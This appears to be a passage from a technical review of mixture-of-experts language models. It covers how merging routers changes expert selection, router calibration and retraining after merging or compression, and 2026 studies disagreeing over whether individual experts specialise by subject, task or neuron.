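### Averaging scores selects a compromise

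Take a layer with three experts that runs only the best one. For some token, source model A gives the experts scores of 3, 2 and 0, and source model B gives them 0, 2 and 3. Averaging the two router matrices has the same effect as averaging the scores, provided the input is the same:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in model A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Scores in model B | 0 | 2 | 3 |
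| Averaged scores | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Softmax of the averaged scores | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two softmaxes | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Model A runs expert 1 and model B runs expert 3. The merged router runs expert 2, which was the second choice in both.

The last two rows of the table put the experts in opposite orders. The softmax of averaged scores is a geometric mean of the two sets of probabilities, rescaled to sum to one:

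$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{z_A+z_B}{2}\right)_j = \frac{\sqrt{p_{A,j}\,p_{B,j}}}{\sum_k \sqrt{p_{A,k}\,p_{B,k}}}$$

A geometric mean is small whenever either factor is small. An expert with a moderate probability in both models therefore scores higher than one with a high probability in model A and almost none in model B.

Averaging the probabilities wouldn't solve the problem either, because experts 1 and 3 would tie. If A is a mathematics model and B is a code model, a useful merged router has to behave like A's router on mathematics and B's router on code. This may be possible, since the two kinds of text produce different vectors, but a plain average doesn't use that difference.

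### How often the selection changes

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this problem, which they call routing breakdown, in *When Model Merging Breaks Routing*. They fine-tuned one copy of OLMoE for mathematics and another for code, then merged them with WUDI, a method that adjusts the combined weights to reduce interference between the two sets of changes. In the merged model, 50.11% of expert selections differed from those of the source models. Across the model's 16 layers, 99.98% of tokens had at least one changed selection, with an average of 8.02 per token.

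A "selection" is apparently one layer's whole choice of experts for one token, since 50.11% of 16 layers is 8.02. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per layer, so a layer may count as changed even if seven of its eight experts are the same. The 99.98% figure adds little to the 50.11% figure, because if each layer independently had a 50% chance of changing, only one token in 65,536 would pass through all 16 layers without a change.

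A router can select different experts even when the model's weights haven't changed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran identical Qwen3-30B-A3B weights in two programs, one for generating text and one for training. The programs round numbers slightly differently, which changed about 10% of the routers' selections and gave 94% of tokens a different selection in at least one layer.

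Nearly every token in the merged OLMoE had some change, which is unsurprising given that background. The share of changed layers is more informative. It was about half, compared with about 10% from rounding alone, though the rounding figure comes from a different model.

Rounding can change which experts the router selects because the experts just above and just below the cutoff often have nearly equal scores. Larger disturbances also mostly reorder experts near the cutoff. *EAC-MoE* (2025) compares the experts selected before and after compressing a model's weights to 2 bits each. Of the experts that were no longer selected, 95.9% still ranked in the top 16.

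Small score changes can still add up to a noticeable difference in a model's predictions. Ma and colleagues measured how far the two programs' next-word predictions diverged, then made the training program use the experts the other program had selected. This halved the divergence, bringing it close to that of a dense model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison of two programs, in which large differences in the output scores became more common as the programs selected different experts in more layers.

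The three-expert example exaggerates how much merging changes the scores. The change from model A's scores to the merged scores is 59% of the length of A's score vector in that example, whereas Huang and colleagues report a change below 10% for over 90% of tokens. But their measure may understate the effect on routing, because it divides by a length that includes the part of the scores all experts share. With scores of 10.2, 10.1 and 10.0, lowering the first by 0.2 changes the vector by about 1% but moves that expert from first place to tied for last. Ahrac and colleagues found a large shared part under training with a balancing loss, which OLMoE's developers also used.

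To find out whether the changed selections mattered, Huang and colleagues swapped routers between the models. When they replaced only the router in each source model with the merged model's averaged router, the source model got worse at its own subject, which is good evidence that the averaged router does damage. When they put each source router into the merged model, the merged model improved substantially at that source's subject. This second swap can't serve as a repair, because somebody would have to know in advance whether a text was mathematics or code.

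### Calculating a better router

Huang and colleagues' remedy, Hessian-aware router calibration (HARC), calculates one router that imitates each source router on that source's subject. It starts from a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are equal:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Let *W*ₛ be the router of source model *s*, and *D*ₛ sample text on its subject. The ideal merged router *W* minimises the total divergence from the source routers:

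$$\min_W \; \sum_s \; \mathbb{E}_{u\sim D_s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W_s u)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(W u)\big)\Big]$$

The softmax prevents a direct solution, so the method replaces the divergence with an approximation that is accurate for small changes. If *d* = (*W* − *W*ₛ)*u* is the change in the scores and *p*ₛ the source router's probabilities, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H_s\, d, \qquad H_s = \mathrm{diag}(p_s) - p_s p_s^{\top}$$

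The matrix *H* is the Hessian, or table of second derivatives, that gives the method its name. The expression on the left is half the variance of the score changes, with each expert weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every score therefore adds nothing to the expression, and changing the score of an expert with almost no probability adds little. In the three-expert example, the score changes relative to model A are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The approximation gives 0.33 and the exact divergence is 0.45, so the approximation is rough for changes that large.

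The approximate cost is quadratic in the router weights, which means that setting its derivative to zero gives ordinary linear equations. With all the rows of a router written as one long vector *w*, they are

$$\Big(\sum_s M_s\Big)\, w = \sum_s M_s\, w_s, \qquad M_s = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim D_s}\big[H_s \otimes u u^{\top}\big]$$

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the first matrix multiplies a whole copy of the second. The solution is an average weighted by *M*, which measures how much each source's routing depends on each combination of weights. Suppose a single weight is 2 in the mathematics router, with importance 9, and 0 in the code router, with importance 1. The merged weight is then 1.8, whereas a plain average would be 1.

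Some combinations of weights hardly affect the routing in the sample text, which makes the equations unstable, so Huang and colleagues multiply all the off-diagonal entries of *M* by 0.9. For 64 experts and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, *M* would also take over 250 gigabytes per layer, so they never build it. They solve the equations by the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess step by step and uses only the product of *M* with a vector. This took about 256 steps on average.

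The method works through the layers in order. For each layer, it runs the sample text through the merged model, with the earlier routers already corrected, and uses the resulting vectors as *u*. The calculation took 36 minutes for OLMoE, compared with less than 5 for a plain merge. The method uses no gradient descent, so it counts as closed-form calibration.

HARC corrects little besides averaged router weights. Its equations compare the source and merged routers on the same input. If there is only one source router, as in a swap that keeps the recipient's router, they would return it unchanged, however much the experts or earlier layers had changed. *EAC-MoE* describes a calibration that responds to changed inputs. It adjusts each router on the compressed model's inputs so that the router's outputs resemble those from before compression, which stops the changes from accumulating from layer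 to layer.

### What calibration recovers

Huang and colleagues tested six ways of merging the two OLMoE models, with and without HARC. The overall score averages two mathematics tests and two programming tests. The separate models, each tested on its own subject, score 40.05. The last column gives the part of the shortfall from 40.05 that calibration made up.

| Merging method | Merged model | With HARC | Loss recovered |
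|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 34.43 | 34.93 | 9% |
| Fisher merging | 35.03 | 35.20 | 3% |
| TIES | 36.13 | 36.67 | 14% |
| DARE | 36.67 | 37.20 | 16% |
| RegMean | 37.14 | 37.58 | 15% |
| WUDI | 38.08 | 38.96 | 45% |

Merging hurt programming most. On HumanEval+, a set of short coding problems, the separate code model scored 33.50 and the plain average 20.27. HARC raised that to 20.73, recovering less than half a point of the 13 lost. WUDI without any calibration reached 28.73, so the merging method made far more difference than correcting the routers afterward. Much of the loss probably comes from averaging the experts and attention, because a token can then reach the right expert and still be processed by damaged weights.

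HARC leaves some misrouting in place, which may explain part of the unrecovered loss. With WUDI, it reduced the average divergence between merged and source routers only from 0.00508 to 0.00484, about 5%. Huang and colleagues also describe the merged router as much closer to the originals in the deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with such a small fall in the average. With RegMean, the divergence fell by 22%, but the score improved half as much as with WUDI. A merged model can also improve while its routing moves further from that of its sources. Fine-tuning the merged WUDI model on the calibration text raised the score to 38.35, even though it increased the divergence to 0.00544.

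Huang and colleagues also merged three OLMoE models, adding one for chat, and repeated the two-model merge on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gains were small, but the overall score rose in all 17 comparisons. HARC kept 42% of its gain when calibrated on general web text instead of mathematics and code.

In the merged OLMoE, the divergence stays low through the early layers and rises sharply from layer 11. Calibrating only the last four layers gave 36% of the full gain, and calibrating the last eight gave 52%. Almost half the gain therefore depends on calibrating the first eight layers too, even though the divergence there is low. Small corrections in those layers may help by changing the inputs to all the later ones.

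On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, plain averaging loses only 0.59 points, compared with 5.62 on OLMoE. It scores 75.24, while the separate mathematics and code models average 75.83. HARC raises the plain average to 75.51. Huang and colleagues name WUDI with HARC, at 75.11, as the best combination, but plain averaging scores higher in their own table, even without HARC. They take the gains from HARC as confirmation that routing breakdown follows from the router's structure, whatever the model. The results suggest that some misrouting occurs in both models but has little effect on the larger one's scores. Gentler fine-tuning or the model's size could explain the smaller effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

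### When the experts change and the router stays

The best evidence on keeping a router while changing its experts comes from compression, where developers alter a single model's experts to save memory. Hyeon and Do (2026) compared six compression methods in *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* Two remove experts, two approximate each expert with fewer numbers ("editing" in the paper's terms), and two merge similar experts within a layer. All six leave the router rows for the remaining experts unchanged.

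For the removal of experts, Hyeon and Do split the change in a layer's output into three parts. Let *T* be the experts selected both before and after, *D* those selected only before, and *R* their replacements. With weights *g* before and *g′* after, the change is

$$\Delta y = \sum_{i\in T} (g_i - g'_i)\,E_i(u) \;+\; \sum_{i\in D} g_i\,E_i(u) \;-\; \sum_{i\in R} g'_i\,E_i(u)$$

The first sum is usually not zero even if every selected expert survives, because changes in earlier layers alter the scores and therefore the weights. (For simplicity, the formula gives the experts the same input *u* in both models, although that input changes too.) The size of an expert's output doesn't depend on how many parameters produced it, so the error from these weight changes need not be considerable just because an expert has over a million parameters, contrary to Hyeon and Do's argument.

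Their measurements are more persuasive. They ran 100 questions through Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and its compressed versions, and compared which eight experts the router selected in each layer. Whether experts were removed, edited or merged, the selections overlapped less with the original ones in deeper layers. The router's probabilities also changed in most layers, and changed most when experts were removed.

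Hyeon and Do repair the routers by training them while freezing all other weights. Gradient descent adjusts the routers until the compressed model's next-word probabilities on ordinary web text resemble those of the original model. The routers are 0.04% of Qwen's weights, and training them took about two hours on 3,000 text samples. The table shows selected results for Qwen, in percent. The compressed models keep 62.5% of the expert capacity, except in the two rows marked 75%. For models compressed by removing experts, 62.5% means keeping 80 of 128 experts per layer.

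| Compression method | Test | Original | Compressed | After router training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAP (removal) | HumanEval, code | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.1 |
| CFES (removal) | GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.3 | 62.1 | 66.5 |
| CFES, 75% kept | GSM8K | 86.3 | 41.2 | 64.8 |
| CFES, 75% kept | HumanEval | 93.9 | 13.4 | 70.1 |
| MoBE (editing) | MATH, competition problems | 27.1 | 24.4 | 46.1 |
| HC-SMoE (merging) | MMLU | 71.1 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
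| M-SMoE (merging) | HumanEval | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Router training raised the HumanEval score from 13.4 to 70.1 without changing the experts, so the surviving experts could already support most of the original model's programming ability, and the old router wasn't using them well. This case is unusual, though. Before router training, the CFES model did worse on GSM8K with 75% of its experts than with 62.5%, so something other than lost capacity had gone wrong. Router training helped little where compression had done little harm, as with REAP, and it couldn't restore a skill whose score had fallen to zero.

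After router training, the MoBE model beats the original on MATH by 19 points. The original's 27.1% is suspiciously low for a model that solves 39% of the harder problems from the AIME competition, so the grading probably missed many correct answers because of their format. Router training may have raised the score more by changing how the model writes its answers than by improving its ability.

Even a real gain from training the router doesn't prove that misrouting caused the drop in performance. Hyeon and Do train the router to match the original model's predictions, not its choice of experts. The router can get closer to those predictions by sending tokens away from badly damaged experts, even if the original model never routed them that way.

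Router training helped Mixtral 8x7B less than Qwen. Hyeon and Do attribute this to Mixtral's router having only 28 possible pairs of experts, while Qwen's can choose among about 1.4 trillion sets of eight. But three of the six methods had already reduced Mixtral's GSM8K score from about 62% to 3% or less, and router training doesn't help once a model has collapsed. With HC-SMoE, which left both models working, training added 0.6 points on GSM8K for Mixtral and 1.6 for Qwen, a much smaller difference than the number of combinations might suggest.

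A developer repairing a compressed model can use the original as a reference for how it should behave, but no such reference exists after a transplant, because the new expert is meant to change the recipient's behavior. The developer could instead use the donor as the reference on the new expert's subject and the old recipient on everything else, much as HARC uses its two source models. The sample text would then have to cover both the new expert's subject and the subjects that the transplant was supposed to leave alone.

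## What individual experts respond to

Such a repair requires sample text on the new expert's subject, which assumes that the expert has one. If one expert in a layer handled chemistry and another handled French, a developer could copy the chemistry expert and expect some knowledge of chemistry to come with it. But copying an expert would transfer no identifiable skill if every expert contributes a little to everything.

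Five studies from 2026 reach seemingly incompatible conclusions about what individual experts respond to. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what they measured. Some count how often an expert runs, some measure how much its output changes the residual stream, and one examines the neurons inside it.

### The early search for subject experts

Mixture-of-experts layers are designed to save computation, but many researchers also hoped that the experts would specialize by subject. In the best-known early check, the developers of Mixtral 8x7B reported in 2024 that they saw no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it. The patterns they did see had more to do with syntax. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites this result as one of several early failures to find clear roles for experts.

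The technical reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 show more specialization than Mixtral's, with these models routing different kinds of text to different experts. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect that Mixtral was unusual because its developers probably upcycled it, starting its experts as copies of one dense network. Mixtral also has only eight large experts per layer, so its result is a poor guide to current models with hundreds of small ones.

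### How far subjects share experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, make the strongest recent case that experts don't divide by subject. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and ran the questions through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an older DeepSeek model with 16 billion weights. For each question they recorded the router's probabilities at the last token. They averaged these within each domain and kept the top *k* experts, where *k* is the number that the model normally runs. To compare the sets *A* and *B* of two domains, they used the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared experts divided by the number in either set:

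$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The sets of top experts for different domains had an average similarity of 0.87 in all three models. Two sets of eight that share seven experts score 0.78, so a typical pair of domains differed by one expert at most. In each layer, between one and five experts ranked near the top in almost every domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues call this group a standing committee. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a committee of four received 70.5% of the routing weight.

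That share is less lopsided than it sounds, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs six routed experts per token, and any four of them would receive 67% if all six had equal weights. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all experts receive the same weight and close to 1 when a few receive everything, has the same problem. If the same *k* of *E* experts always ran with equal weights, it would be 1 − *k*/*E*, which is 0.88 for OLMoE, 0.91 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.94 for Qwen3. The reported values are only slightly higher, at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. Wang, Xu and colleagues take the high value for Qwen3 to mean that a larger pool of experts strengthens the committee, but both the share and the coefficient mostly reflect the fact that the same experts ran for every domain.

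Recording only the last token probably explains much of the overlap. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end in the same words whatever the subject, and the model's next output should always be a letter. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found a similar effect in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In its last layers, the model used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question as to read an article on the history of Wimbledon. The experts it used diverged once it began to write its answer to the exam question. The researchers attribute the similarity to late layers already representing the opening of the answer, which in gpt-oss-20b is nearly always the same.

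Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. They again found small committees, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers they list, the web-text committees have 28 members in total, and 8 of those also belong to the same layer's MMLU committee, compared with about one expected by chance. So a few experts are used heavily on very different kinds of text, but most committee members are used heavily on only one kind.

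They also tested whether the committees matter by setting their routing weights to zero in one layer at a time. In layer 10, where the committee is a single expert, this cut the share of correct MMLU answers from 39% to 9%, and the model gave no answer to 36% of the questions. Blind guessing would get 25% right, so the change damaged the model's ability to answer at all. The test didn't zero the weights of other busy experts for comparison, so it doesn't show that committee members matter more than they do.

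Routing differs more between subjects when measured over whole texts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 passages of general web text with 100 of mathematical text in five models. Passages from the same collection had more similar vectors than passages from different collections, and passages with more similar vectors tended to use experts more similarly. But in gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues found that experts drew on 16 collections of text roughly in proportion to their size.

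### Why similar vectors reach the same experts

Because a router is only a matrix, two tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick build their account of specialisation on this fact. For two vectors *u* and *v*, they bound the difference between the scores:

$$\|W_r u - W_r v\| \;\le\; \|W_r \Pi\|\,\|\Pi(u-v)\| \;+\; \|W_r(I-\Pi)(u-v)\|$$

Here Π keeps only the directions in which token vectors vary most, and the last term covers the rest, which is small in practice. In all five models, tokens with similar vectors had similar scores. Any specialisation among the experts therefore depends on how earlier layers arrange the vectors, since the router only divides the vectors among the experts according to that arrangement.

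Similar scores don't imply similar vectors, because tokens with very different vectors sometimes had similar scores. Each of DeepSeek-V3's routers has 256 rows in a space of 7,168 dimensions, so a vector can change in at least 6,912 dimensions without affecting any score. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call similar vectors both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but their measurements support only the claim that they are sufficient.

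A word's vector absorbs more context in deeper layers, so the same word can activate different experts in different texts. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated mostly the same experts in the first layer whether it appeared in an everyday sentence or a text about code, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

The load-balancing loss also affects which differences between vectors influence the router's choice of experts. Suppose every token's vector is the sum of a part μ that all tokens share and a part specific to that token. If the router responded strongly to μ, it would send every token to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that, when scores are small, minimising a simplified balancing loss makes μ add the same amount to every expert's score, so μ no longer affects the selection. The routers of gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, respond weakly to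 the direction of μ. Those of Trinity-Mini-Base, whose developers balanced the load without such a loss, don't show this weak response.

Their most surprising result is that changing the writer of a mathematics solution changed which experts ran about as much as changing the problem did. They took solutions written by 60 language models to 30 problems from a 2025 competition, and passed these texts through three mixture-of-experts models. For each text, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing, and they compared these sets by Jaccard similarity. They compared sets only within the same mixture-of-experts model, because the numbering of experts is arbitrary. The sets overlapped by about 60% for two writers' solutions to one problem, and also for one writer's solutions to two different problems. They overlapped far more for repeated solutions to one problem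 by one writer.

The 60% figure means little by itself. If it takes a fraction *s* of the experts to cover 80% of the routing, two random sets of that size overlap by about *s*/(2 − *s*), which is 33% when *s* is 0.5 and 67% when *s* is 0.8. The comparison between pairs is more informative, and suggests that a writer's wording and layout affect the routing about as much as the problem does. But this isn't evidence against subject experts, because all the texts were competition mathematics and a mathematics expert would have run for every one.

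### Labels for single experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that most experts do have a job, but a much narrower one than a subject. They point out that a selected expert may return a vector close to zero, so they rank text by the length of the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream, *g*‖*E*(*u*)‖, where *g* is its routing weight. Their procedure has three steps:

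1. Run two million tokens of varied text through the model in 32-token passages, and keep for each expert the 40 passages with its largest single contribution.
2. Show 20 of these passages to a language model, along with the words that the expert's output makes more likely, and ask for a one-sentence description of what the expert does.
3. Give the description to a language model with 10 further passages from the 40 and 10 from other experts in the same layer, and ask which ones fit.

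They grade the answers by the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the fraction of the chosen passages that belonged to the expert and *R* the fraction of the expert's passages that the language model chose. Most experts they labelled in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B scored above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another completes abbreviations from fantasy role-playing games, and an expert in Qwen3 responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

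Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method with a harder test, and the average score was only 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. Part of the gap arises because only 15% of the passages in the harder test belonged to the expert, compared with half in the original test. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26 on the harder test and 0.67 on the original.

The choice of passages matters more. Lasy and colleagues tested the labels on ordinary text routed to the expert, while the original test used only the passages where the expert contributed most. An average OLMoE expert processes 250,000 of two million tokens, and its label is based on 20 passages.

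Suppose an expert runs for 900 ordinary words, adding a vector of length 0.1 each time, and for 100 closing brackets, adding a vector of length 2. Ordinary words make up 90% of its inputs, but brackets account for 69% of the total length of what it adds and for all 40 of its strongest examples. Two studies could therefore label it differently, one as a general-purpose expert and the other as a bracket expert, without either being mistaken.

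To test whether a label predicts what an expert does, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences from the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases the labelled expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected next word, and it wasn't selected for 80% of the sentences written for other experts. However, OLMoE selects 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so every selected expert is among the top eight. Under even routing, an expert would not be selected for 87.5% of tokens. The test shows that the labels help predict when an expert runs, but it is less informative about how much the expert contributes.

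Their specialisation scores use no labels. Herbst and colleagues divided the model's vocabulary into clusters of related words, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones. They then compared an expert's distribution over the clusters, *p*, with the average for its layer, *q*, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

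With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a layer's tokens are split evenly between two clusters and an expert's tokens are split 90 to 10, the expert scores 0.15. Each expert gets one score for the tokens it receives and another for the words its output makes more likely.

In OLMoE the output score rises sharply in the late layers, and most sharply with 5,000 clusters. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts carry out narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects. But narrower clusters raise the score of nearly any expert, because merging clusters can only hide differences. The rise with depth is also hard to interpret, because their method of reading words from an expert's output is unreliable in early layers. The labels are better evidence that experts carry out narrow tasks.

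### Unrelated jobs in one expert

Lasy and colleagues propose that a single-sentence description fits the tokens an expert ordinarily receives so poorly because each expert serves many narrow, largely unrelated domains, such as "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs" for one expert and "medical conditions" and "electronic components" for another.

Lasy and colleagues found these combinations with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a token's vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. Many of the features correspond to something a person can recognise. For each expert, they estimated how far each feature lifts the expert's score above the cutoff for selection. They then took the 20 features with the strongest effect and assigned each feature's description to one of about 50 topics. If an expert responded to a single topic, all 20 features would fall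 under it, while 20 random features would cover 16.6 topics on average. The experts' features covered an average of 11.3 topics in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE.

Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections of features, but far from having one topic each. The method may make experts look more mixed than they are, because it assigns each feature to only one expert. Several experts run for every token, so a feature that fits one expert's main topic could be assigned to another expert that responds to it slightly more.

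Training plausibly produces such combinations because topics that rarely occur together, such as spices and preprocessor directives, can use the same neurons without interfering with each other. Closely related topics would often occur together and interfere. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that load balancing spreads the tokens of one subject over many experts when a training batch covers few subjects. This reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches had four million tokens.

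In the harder test, descriptions based on the features scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of the 100 tokens that most often reach each expert. Even with the feature-based descriptions, about half the passages on gpt-oss-20b that seemed to fit an expert's description had never reached that expert.

Lasy and colleagues also predicted the routing directly, without descriptions. In one layer of OLMoE, predictions based only on the token's word had an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.74 for predictions based on the features. In a layer of gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. Word identity thus predicts routing fairly well in OLMoE but poorly in gpt-oss-20b, which may be one reason studies of different models disagree about how much it matters.

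### Neurons inside the experts

An expert's output is itself a sum, with one term for each of its internal neurons:

$$E(u) = \sum_i a_i(u)\, w_i$$

Here *a* is the number that neuron *i* computes from the token's vector, and *w* is that neuron's column of the down matrix. The neurons that do a job could therefore be a few within one expert, or they could be spread across many experts.

Herbst and colleagues tested how well single neurons track single concepts in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones. They used 58 concepts, such as verbs, superscripts in LaTeX and loops in code. For each concept, they chose the *k* neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without it, and trained a simple classifier on only those neurons. A classifier using one neuron from the best expert often scored nearly perfectly, while dense models usually needed more neurons. OLMoE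 did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many weights per token. Models that run a smaller fraction of their experts also did better than Mixtral, which runs a quarter of them.

Two aspects of the test favour mixture-of-experts models. The search for the best neuron covered 4.7 million neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only about 350,000 in the dense Qwen3-4B. Each expert's classifier also used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. Herbst and colleagues balanced their samples before this filtering and describe no rebalancing afterwards. If 95% of the tokens that reached an expert were verbs, a classifier that always answered "verb" would score 0.97. The router may therefore account for some of the clean results, and if so, an expert would look less specialised with a different router.

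Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for the neurons that matter to a whole domain. Their measure of a neuron's importance for a body of text *D* combines how often and how strongly it contributes:

$$I_i(D) = \|w_i\|\,\sqrt{\sum_{t\in D}\big(g(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2}$$

The routing weight *g* is zero whenever the router doesn't select the neuron's expert. The documents fall into nine groups: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese text, each as both free text and multiple-choice questions, plus program code. For each group and layer, the most important 6.25% of neurons were selected, once on each half of the documents. Each overlap in the table is the percentage of selected neurons that two sets share.

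| Model | Overlap, same group | Overlap, different groups | Experts linked to a group | Their share of the group's own neurons | Extra routing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 16% | 83% | 26 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 14% | 83% | 19 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 13% | 83% | 21 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 18% | 83% | 20 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 23% | 66% | 4 points |
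| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 17% | 72% | 14 points |

Random sets would overlap by about 6%. A group's "own" neurons are those selected only for that group. Zhou and colleagues counted the "own" neurons of all nine groups in each expert. They linked an expert to a group if that group's share of the count was significantly larger than its share in the whole layer. The last column gives how much more of the routing these experts received on their own group's text than on other text.

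Some experts have a clear bias towards one domain, and the router sends them more text from that domain. But they also contain neurons that matter to other domains, and they run on text from those domains too. One study can therefore find domain differences in routing while another finds no expert that belongs to a single domain.

Zhou and colleagues also separated the effect of domain from that of word identity by comparing only words that occur in all the domains. These words account for part of the overlap between domains, but most of the difference between domains remained. The same word therefore engages partly different neurons in a medical text and in program code.

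A domain, in their sense, includes more than subject matter. Free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35% of their selected neurons on average, compared with 61% to 67% within one format. Both halves of each group also came from the same datasets, so a dataset's style could raise the overlap within a format. This fits the finding that changing the writer of a mathematics solution changed the routing as much as changing the problem did.

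The importance measure includes routing, so differences in neuron importance between domains could simply reflect differences in routing. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, the correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing weakened but remained in every model. The median correlation was 0.37 to 0.67 before the correction and 0.16 to 0.38 after it.

They ranked neurons by importance before and after the first stage of instruction tuning, and the two rankings correlated at 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model. Later stages of fine-tuning barely changed the rankings. Pretraining changed them much more, with a correlation of only 0.34 between OLMoE's first and last saved versions. These results matter for swaps between siblings because they imply that neurons in corresponding positions keep roughly the same importance, although a neuron's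 effect could change even if its importance didn't.

### Which disagreements remain

The geometric account is consistent with the other findings. Texts on one subject tend to have similar vectors, so a router that follows the vectors will show some division by subject. It will also show division by format, writing style or expected answer wherever these affect the vectors. The standing committee finding mostly concerns one position in one kind of prompt, so it provides little evidence about routing over a whole document.

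Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues both examined OLMoE, so their disagreement doesn't come from studying different models. They agree that an expert can run for a wide range of text, but disagree on whether its largest contributions reveal its function or are only the most visible part of what it does. The answer depends on whether the many small contributions matter to the model's predictions, which neither study tested.

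Models probably also differ in how much their experts specialize by domain. Zhou and colleagues found that routing in most models was clearly biased by domain, but each expert in gpt-oss-20b seems to receive different kinds of text in nearly the same proportions as they occur in the input. gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer, while the models in their study have 60 to 256. Fewer, larger experts may each handle a wider range of text, but the two studies also used different text and different measures, so the number of experts is only one possible cause.

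### Why selection doesn't prove a skill

A router selects its top *k* experts even when none of them suits the token. It can therefore select an expert often for chemistry text because the others scored lower, even though that expert contributes almost nothing to the output.

An expert's large contribution to an answer isn't proof of its ability either. In DeepSeek-V3, 464 routed experts work on each token, together with attention and the shared experts. By the time a chemistry question reaches a late expert, earlier layers may already have computed the answer, and the expert may only turn it into the right word. Other experts in the layer might do the same job if it were missing. The router's choice is also a doubtful guide to ability, since Yoon and colleagues found better combinations of experts than the router's on tokens where the model's predictions were uncertain.

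Other researchers have linked particular experts to a language, to programming or to the refusal of harmful requests. Lasy and colleagues similarly argue that such results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but not what else it does. Testing whether a skill depends on an expert requires removing or replacing the expert and measuring the skill.

### What would travel with an expert

None of the five studies moved an expert to another model, but their accounts lead to different expectations.

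If Herbst and colleagues are right, moving a single expert could transfer a small operation, such as closing LaTeX brackets. A developer could easily test this by moving the expert and counting unclosed brackets in the recipient model's output. The move wouldn't transfer mathematical ability as a whole, and a model that already closes its brackets would gain nothing.

If Lasy and colleagues are right, swapping an expert has side effects on seemingly unrelated subjects. Replacing an expert to improve the handling of preprocessor directives could change what the model writes about spices. The new expert also brings unrelated functions of its own, and the recipient's router will send it the kinds of tokens the old expert handled. Tests on the target subject alone would miss this damage, so a developer would have to test the model on a broad range of text.

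Copying an expert from the standing committee, the group that is busy across subjects, is likely to affect every subject at once, which is a reason to leave these experts alone. Less busy experts would be safer to move, but Wang, Xu and colleagues found that specialised terms were spread over many of them.

According to the geometric account, an expert handles tokens whose vectors fall in a particular region of its own model's vector space. A sibling model that arranges its vectors in nearly the same way would send the expert similar tokens. An unrelated model has no corresponding region until someone aligns the two spaces, and even then it may divide text among its experts differently.

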